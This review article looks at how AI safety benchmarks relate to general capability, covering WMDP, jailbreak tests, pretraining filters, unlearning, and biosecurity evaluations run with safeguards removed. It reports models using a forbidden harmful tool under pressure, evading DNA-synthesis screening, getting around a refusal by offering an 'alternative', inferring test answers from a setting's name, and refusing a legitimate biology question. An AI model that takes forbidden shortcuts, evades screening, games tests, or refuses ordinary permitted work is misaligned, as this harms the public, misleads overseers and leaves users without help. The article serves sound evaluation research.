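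More recent evidence supports the use of a single score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined the answers question by question. A statistical model with one underlying ability predicted the answers to knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as one with two. Summarisation was an exception, so "general capability" doesn't cover every useful skill equally well.

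### Hazardous knowledge and resistance to attack

The hazard test in Ren and colleagues' study was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A high score means that a model knows things that could be useful to someone trying to build a weapon, but as the word "proxy" suggests, it doesn't prove that the model can help build one.

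Ren and colleagues inverted the scores, so less knowledge counted as greater safety. They write correlations as percentages, so −87.5% means −0.875.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP, chemical security | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, three methods | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |

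Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The jailbreak rows come from HarmBench, a set of 410 harmful behaviors, and measure how often a model resisted prompts designed to get past its refusals.

For comparison, the ordinary tests correlated 67.5% with one another on average, and GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, correlated 77.7% with the capability score. Hazardous knowledge follows general capability as closely as ordinary scientific knowledge does. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% in magnitude as low, so two of the three jailbreak results were low and one was slightly above the threshold. All three were negative, so the more capable models in this group resisted jailbreaks slightly less well.

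These figures are for chat models, most of which had presumably received some safety tuning. Ren and colleagues say that their results generally don't change much with base models, but they don't say this about WMDP specifically. The base models' results probably aren't very different, because a multiple-choice factual question gives a model little reason to refuse.

A rank correlation does not measure how steep a trend is. A correlation of −87.5% means that the more capable of two models nearly always has more knowledge of hazardous biology, but the gap could be two percentage points or thirty.

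### Behavior with competence held constant

Jailbreak tests measure competence as well as willingness, since a model that complies may still fail to produce anything harmful. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of competence. They gave a model a simulated job and two software tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which was supposed to finish the task. The instructions forbade using the harmful tool and described the consequences of using it.

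The researchers rigged the safe tool to always return an error. Meanwhile, the model received increasingly insistent messages about deadlines, money or other pressures, and the researchers recorded whether it switched to the harmful tool. Using that tool took no skill, so a weak model could do it as easily as a strong one.

The benchmark has 5,874 such tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases and OpenAI's o4-mini in 15.8%. The rate for o4-mini rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the same tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings unchanged.

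In PropensityBench, the correlation between general capability and safe behavior was only about 0.10. However, capability was measured roughly, by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of just 62.1% between an earlier version of those ratings and their own capability score. The models had also had safety tuning, so the result mainly shows that more capable models don't reliably have better safety tuning. Since no user asked for anything harmful, PropensityBench measures readiness to take forbidden shortcuts, which may differ from willingness to fulfil harmful requests.

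### Why the trends can differ

Hazardous knowledge can rise steeply across models while red-team success stays flat, because the tests measure different things. For example, the hypothetical Models A and B both complied with 90% of harmful requests before safety tuning, but B gave six times as much useful help, a difference that their compliance rates alone would not show.

The crowdworkers who red-teamed Anthropic's models could often tell whether a model had complied with a request, but not whether its answer was any good. A flat red-team result therefore gives little reassurance about larger models. WMDP comes closer to measuring the quality of answers.

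Some mixed measures can rate a model as safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with several steps, and it gives a model that tries and fails the same credit as one that refuses. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it on 18 models that had also completed two other safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B got the safest score, 0.89 out of 1, and was one of the weakest of the 18 at hard science questions. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.78. But weak models did not always get safe scores. Mistral-Nemo was even worse at the science questions and scored 0.35 on AgentHarm.

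Scores on tests of behavior can also change with capability. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning they tended more to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Capability had a −66.8% correlation with scores on the sycophancy test, where higher scores mean less sycophancy. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to track capability while tests of behavior may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability.

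### What the 2026 comparisons add

Newer studies mostly agree that resistance to harmful requests has little to do with capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging scores on two question-and-answer tests and compared it with how well models resisted jailbreak prompts. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Both correlations are positive, while Ren and colleagues' were negative, although the studies used different models and attacks. If capability itself made models easier or harder to jailbreak, the sign would probably be more consistent.

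The developer seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues found that, among the seven companies with at least three models, the company behind a model accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak ranking that remained after adjusting for capability. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to argue for extreme positions, including on radicalisation. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak. All were among the most capable models of their time, so general capability can't explain much of the gap.

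Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a small group of models can be badly misleading. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models wrongly flag harmless behavior as unsafe, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A single correlation from a handful of models is therefore weak evidence, particularly if several of the models come from the same company.

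Desai and colleagues ran the broadest check of whether safety benchmarks differ in how closely they follow capability. They dropped eight unreliable benchmarks and compared model rankings on the remaining 48. Scores on the benchmarks they grouped as "unsafe behavior" had a strong negative correlation with capability, meaning that more capable models did worse. Scores on refusal benchmarks didn't follow capability in this way. The overall pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after it.

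They also found that benchmarks often rank models alike because the benchmarks share a format, which complicates the contrast between WMDP and the jailbreak tests. One multiple-choice test of refusal agreed better with other multiple-choice tests than with refusal tests that required written answers. In one analysis, whether a language model graded the answers strongly predicted which benchmarks agreed, and knowing whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing did not improve the prediction.

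WMDP is multiple-choice, like several of the tests behind Ren and colleagues' capability score, while jailbreak tests involve free-form replies. The format may therefore explain some of the difference between −87.5% and −28.4%, but probably not all of it. Ren and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Its correlation with capability was 76.8% for questions with a clear answer and −37.3% for ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't settle the answer, so a multiple-choice format alone doesn't guarantee a close correlation.

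### From knowledge to practical help

Ren and colleagues conclude from the WMDP results that models' potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" as they become more capable. This conclusion goes further than a multiple-choice test can support. Recognising the right answer in a short list is easier than producing it unaided, and much easier than guiding someone through a long procedure and diagnosing what went wrong. OpenAI's red teams found that GPT-4's errors were especially common in longer answers and in instructions with many steps, neither of which multiple-choice questions test.

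A low score on a test of knowledge is fairly reassuring, provided the model really tried to answer, because a model that doesn't know the basic facts of a subject is unlikely to give good guidance on it. A high score is harder to interpret. Once most models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test can't distinguish a model that would be a real help from one that has only learned textbook facts.

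### Correlation and cause

It is also unclear why hazardous knowledge rises with capability. A more capable model has usually trained on more text, which may include more virology papers and more writing about software flaws. Alternatively, it may work out many of the answers from its general skill in science and programming. Both explanations predict the same strong correlation. The close link with training compute doesn't help to choose between them, because more compute usually means both more text and a better model.

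*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 leading models in 10 languages, for 100 combinations of model and language. Harmful requests succeeded less often where the model did better on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.47. A correlation like this can mislead readers into concluding that knowing a language better makes a model safer in it.

But some models do better than others in every language, and some languages are easier for every model. The researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, which left only how unusually well or badly each model did in each language. The correlation fell to −0.03. The differences in safety therefore followed the model or the language as a whole, and the developer's safety tuning could explain them just as well as the model's general knowledge.

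Ren and colleagues' comparison has only one result per model on each test, so nobody can adjust it in the same way. Many of their 26 chat models also belong to the same families and share training data, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. To find out whether hazardous knowledge can vary independently of general capability, researchers have to change what a model trains on, keep everything else the same, and test it again.

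## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether leaving hazardous documents out of the training text removes hazardous knowledge without harming general capability. Each group trained versions of a model on different text and gave every version the same tests. Most have worked on biology or medicine, where a filter can search for definite facts.

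### Filtering text about biology and weapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reports an experiment on hazardous biology by researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biology terms. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The weak version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a small language model to check flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, so it removed only 4.96%. Every model still trained on the same total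 amount of text.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, but always choosing the longest answer got 46% of these right, so they used two harder subsets. The first contained the 868 multiple-choice questions left after they removed those that three other models could guess from the options alone. The second contained 1,076 questions for which the model never saw the options together, and the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on either subset.

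| Training text | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | Hazardous average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |

On questions testing hazardous knowledge, the unfiltered model averaged 14.7 points above guessing and the strongly filtered model averaged 4.9 points above, so the filter removed about two thirds of the measurable knowledge. When the answer options were hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing.

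The general average covers four ordinary tests of subject knowledge, common sense and reading. It fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weak one, mostly because of a single reading test, so differences this small are probably noise. The strong filter may have slightly reduced subject knowledge, since the score on that test dropped from 44.92% to 43.21%.

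At this size, then, most of the model's knowledge of hazardous biology came from identifiable documents, and the model couldn't reconstruct it from the rest of its training data. This suggests that the close correlation Ren and colleagues found between WMDP scores and capability comes at least partly from the models' training data, and that a developer can weaken it by choosing what to train on.

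Anthropic found a smaller effect when Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. A classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They describe their model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of text they removed. WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). General subject knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

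Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the model's score fell from 8.7 points above guessing to 5.8. The drop looks real, but the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the experiment can't show how much a filter would remove from a model with a lot of it. Chen and colleagues also left the question of how easily someone could restore the knowledge to future work.

Their attempts to improve the filter show how hard it is to predict how well a filter will work. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. With this check, the hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. The more accurate classifier had done well on trial documents that were all written by AI models, and they suspect these were too unlike real training text.

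### Filtering words instead of documents

Very small models contain too little knowledge of weapons for anyone to measure a change in it, so some researchers use medicine as a stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual words and phrases, as well as whole documents, from the training data.

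Even short passages in training documents may affect what a model learns. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, yet it picked up some basic French, apparently from quotations scattered through them. Similarly, a news story about a hospital can teach a model a fact about a drug. A filter that removes whole documents has to either keep that fact or discard the entire story.

With the finer filter, the largest model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It got slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. Rathi and Radford also calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as badly as the largest filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was roughly 1/30. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models.

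To test whether a model can still recognise questions it should refuse when their subject has been filtered out of its training data, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose training data had medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

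### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model. The alternative is unlearning, further training intended to erase particular knowledge. The WMDP paper also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text and is meant to leave its other representations unchanged.

Unlearning can appear to work as well as filtering until someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning, and circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice questions. But its effect soon wore off with further training, even on text unrelated to biology. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to such training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. They report that earlier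 safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

This is probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only makes it harder to reach, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training text, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised scores on hazardous knowledge.

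They don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think a shortage of good training material may be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

More recent work suggests that filtering alone may be less durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text for models of up to about one billion parameters. In some models they also suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining by regularly adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

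At the largest model size, filtering alone withstood 0.10 million tokens, filtering followed by RMU 0.15 million, and filtering with suppression 2.09 million. Adding suppression made filtering last about 20 times as long, with little loss of general performance. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion these models were pretrained on.

Much of the gap between 0.10 million and 300 million tokens probably comes from what the two groups measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which are closer to what matters. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models were still doing worse than their filtered models at the end of the longest test, well after the suppressed models had caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting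 papers.

The effect of filtering might also depend on model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training compute, to recover what a filter had removed. Filters may therefore have a larger initial effect on bigger models but take proportionally less compute to undo.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The filtering experiments try to remove hazardous capability while keeping general capability. Before releasing the two open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, OpenAI instead added as much hazardous capability as it could to a model whose general capability was already fixed.

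Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI never released the resulting models.

The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

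On OpenAI's own biology tests, the further-trained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and lower than o3 on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, it scored about the same as o3. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking, and none of the models, including o3, could complete the exercises on simulated networks without hints.

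According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also found that another downloadable model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

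The second finding is a weaker reason for release than the first. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release is much better than the last. "Worst case" is also slightly overstated, because they had limited training material and acknowledge that restoring the hazardous documents filtered out of pretraining might have raised the scores further.

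The hacking results also bear on whether hazardous skill can rise without general capability. Training aimed at hacking improved scores on the hardest set of puzzles by less than the margin of error. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses, and fixing them would probably also make a model better at ordinary programming. The results come from only one model, though, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general tasks of this kind, which left less room for improvement.

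### What can be separated

Of the hazardous abilities in these experiments, narrow factual knowledge looks the easiest to separate from general capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. When other researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, it was sometimes easier to get harmful output from their safety-tuned models than from those trained on unfiltered text. A filter can therefore reduce a model's competence in a subject while leaving its willingness to help with harmful requests unchanged, or even increasing it.

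Reasoning and coding should be much harder to remove. A model learns to trace a fault through a program or work out why an experiment failed from practice on a large amount of text, not from a short list of documents. A developer who removed that text would lose much of what makes the model useful. This claim is based mostly on argument, since none of these filtering studies tried to remove hacking or reasoning, and researchers still disagree about where models' hacking skill comes from.

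Many harmful tasks need both facts and reasoning, and a filtered model that still reasons well can use facts from another source. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each written so that a non-expert could easily answer it after reading a particular research summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. However, no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

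The researchers reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that involves several specialist papers. A filtered model with a search tool might still make obscure public information clear to a non-expert, as OpenAI worried GPT-4 could. The developer of a closed model could put the same weakness to use by training the model without the hazardous material and giving only trusted scientists access to a database that contains it.

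Filtering also removes legitimate science. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a mix of scientific papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list included terms such as "coronaviruses" and "interferon response", which are common in ordinary medical research. A more lenient filter, which removed a flagged document only if a classifier also rated it as probably hazardous, removed 0.94% of the main training documents, compared with 8.42% for the keywords alone.

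General tests would mostly miss this loss because few of their questions are about virology or immunology, but a vaccine researcher might notice it immediately. Chen and colleagues found that performance dropped first in chemistry and biology when their filter removed too much, and Glarou and Jaggi's models also got worse at biology, though less so than at medicine. Filtering words instead of documents should reduce the loss, but it can't help with facts that vaccine developers and weapon makers both need.

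The most serious objection is that the models were small. Even the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model got fewer than half of the general subject questions right, and O'Brien and colleagues say it was not competitive with other open models of its size. A much stronger model might work out a missing fact from related science that no filter would remove. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

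In the one relevant comparison at a larger scale, OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. It didn't make the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. After similar further training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. They may have differed in other ways, and a model trained on half the text about a subject may still see most of the facts. But the result suggests that a filter has to cut much more than half to work.

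### Why it matters most for downloadable models

A developer's outer safeguards don't apply to downloaded copies of a model, so any protection has to be in the model itself. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people use a model through interfaces that the developer monitors. Filtering the training data is one of the few measures that might still work after a model is downloaded.

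There is little public evidence on how well changing the training data works in commercial models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such experiments cost too much for most academic and non-profit groups, and that AI companies could afford them but reveal very little about their pretraining.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

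The gap in hacking seems to be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the open model with the highest score on its cybersecurity index. Earlier in the year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean the gap has grown.

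OpenAI's 2025 result is also a poor guide to what people can download now because of these newer models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after gpt-oss. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI compared it with. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. If the gap stays at three to seven months, a hazardous ability that first appears in a closed model will usually reach a downloadable one within about half a year, unless the open model's developer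 keeps it out.

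## Tests of biological and chemical knowledge without refusals

The filtering experiments used small models and mostly multiple-choice questions. Developers test their commercial models on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, answering a specialist's question in writing, or finishing a computing job that takes a biologist hours. SecureBio, the non-profit whose tests OpenAI used on gpt-oss, writes many of these tests. It also runs them on new models before release, after the developer has switched off some or all of the safeguards.

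### What the tests contain

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work. In a typical question, as Cai describes it in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's research, something needs troubleshooting and the model has to say which factors the scientist should change. More than one answer can be correct and the model has to select every correct one, so guessing rarely works. If a question had five options and any combination could be right, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

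VCT leaves out both general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material. Three other SecureBio tests cover different subjects. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on subjects that only a handful of specialists know well. The model writes its answers, and graders check them against lists of points that an answer must and must not contain.

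For one of OpenAI's own troubleshooting tests, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had personally used, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then added realistic mistakes and wrote three questions about each procedure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got 48.4% of these right, while an expert at the 80th percentile got 36.4%. On a similar test about well-known published procedures, Astra got 41.4% and an expert at the same percentile got 54%. These comparisons depend a good deal on which experts took each test. A model probably wouldn't be better than experts at private procedures but worse at published ones. More likely, the two expert groups, of 12 and 19 people, weren't equally good, or one set of questions was easier for people.

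Agent tasks give a model software tools and a job to finish. In ReproBAIT, for example, the model reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the published performance.

### Correcting for refusals

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, refuses 40 and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Testers can treat the refusals in three ways.

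| Refusals count as | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 36 ÷ 100 | 36% |
| Not asked | 36 ÷ 60 | 60% |
| Right answers | (36 + 40) ÷ 100 | 76% |

The 60% is the refusal-corrected score, which SecureBio reports. OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" score is the 76%, despite the similar name. If the model's other answers stayed the same, its score without refusals would be between 36% and 76%. The corrected score is a good estimate of this only if the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the rest. If they are harder, and the model would have got only 10 of the 40 right, its score without refusals would be 46%.

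How refusals are counted can determine whether a model passes. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions on tacit, or unwritten, knowledge, and the expert baseline is 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% (38 questions) when refusals counted as wrong and 90% (54 questions) when they counted as right. Leaving out the 16 refused questions would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra is below the baseline on the first count and above it on the other two.

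Correcting a score for refusals is nearly meaningless when a model refuses most of the test. A model that refuses 90% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right could score anywhere from 7% to 97% if it answered every question. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored 64.7% on HPCT and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score, but it refused over 90% of the test.

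A model can refuse a request and still help with it. In one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 began every attempt with a refusal, but then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio's corrected score excludes all such attempts, so it omits some of the help the model gave on this task.

### GPT-6.2 Astra under several safeguard settings

A helpful-only version avoids most of these problems, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares one with safeguarded versions built on the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its findings on 2 December. Some of the versions it tested had full production safeguards. Others could still refuse but lacked the biological classifiers, which are separate filters that block hazardous requests. A "railfree" version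 had neither classifiers nor refusals.

The first version without classifiers scored about 61% on VCT, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on VCT-v2, a revised test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. Both scores were around three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62% on VCT.

These nearly equal scores are some of the best evidence that safeguards don't change a model's competence. In the invented example of Models A and B, the 60% competence after safety tuning was only an assumption. But because VCT avoids overtly hazardous subjects, it can't show whether safeguards also leave competence unchanged on the questions a safeguarded model would refuse.

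On the other knowledge tests, the new model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on HPCT and worse on MBCT and WCB. On ReproBAIT, the railfree version reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of published performance, depending on the task. A figure above 100% means the model's copy outperformed the original tool.

SecureBio also used Advanced Screening Evasion, a hazardous set of agent tasks that measures whether a model can get around the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on customers' orders. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version.

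The most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra tested with classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests on these tasks, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them even with classifiers off. In some of the other cases, it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. With classifiers off, the updated model refused every request.

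This fault would not have helped ordinary users, because every version with production safeguards had refused throughout. It would have mattered if someone had bypassed the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. It also shows that a model's willingness to help can change much faster than its ability. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 2.1% between two models with similar ability at the task, then returned to 100% within about a week.

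*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a less structured test that OpenAI also ran. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a railfree version to look for sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, and concluded that the model "shows weakness" at coming up with new threats. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons. The result is mildly reassuring about people who don't know what to ask for, but it is weak evidence about what an expert could get with careful questions.

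### Agents compared with biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with human experts on three agent tasks. The first was to design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, the second was to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join them, and the third was an earlier screening-evasion task. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They couldn't use AI and had up to five hours for each task.

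On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 for designing DNA, 0.20 for programming the robot and 0.22 for evading screening. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score for designing DNA, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores for programming the robot. The models did worst at evading screening, the only task without a published method to follow.

Liu and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, because three of the eight refused every attempt at screening evasion and have no score on that task. Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of its attempts at designing DNA, so its perfect score is based on fewer than half of them.

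The human scores may also be too low. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and they lost points for faulty programming as well as faulty biology. They spent 175 hours in total, or roughly five hours per submission, so many of them probably reached the time limit.

### Company thresholds

Test results help companies decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's "High" level is for models that could help a novice make a known biological threat, and "Critical", the next level up, is for models that could help an expert create a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. GPT-6.2 Astra is also High, according to its system card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

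Many tests of High capability are no longer useful because new models regularly pass them. To look for Critical capability, OpenAI now asks models to predict the results of real, mostly unpublished experiments, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous research.

| Prediction task | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
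| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which bat-virus proteins allow entry into which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

A helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 on the second task and 0.45 on the third, so refusals weren't hiding much ability. Astra also scored below the threshold on a fourth task, about how a virus and its host evolve together.

The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing them is difficult. The tests can also have ordinary faults. In an older test, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. OpenAI is retiring it, partly because some versions of the model inferred from the name of a software setting that there was always exactly one.

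Anthropic also has two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in another commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

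Stricter safeguards can stop models from helping scientists. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models to research a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The biologist scored the answer from its less restricted predecessor, Opus 5, at 75%, and those from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%. The test had only one question and one judge, but the refusal did not keep the information from anyone, because people can download the open-weight models that gave the better answers.

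All of these tests are in biology, although OpenAI and Anthropic both group chemical weapons with biological ones. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on chemistry, but they don't show whether a model can help when a reaction fails. A good biology score can't show this either, since GPT-6.2 Astra's scores moved in opposite directions even within biology.

### Whether general gains still raise biology scores

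Scores on these tests have clearly risen over several years. Cai reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and the best models now score nearly three times the expert baseline. Progress between successive OpenAI models in 2026 was much less regular.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
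| VCT | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% | about 61% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | slightly higher |
| WCB | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% | lower |

VCT rose with every release. HPCT hardly moved. WCB jumped by 14 points, lost six, and then fell again.

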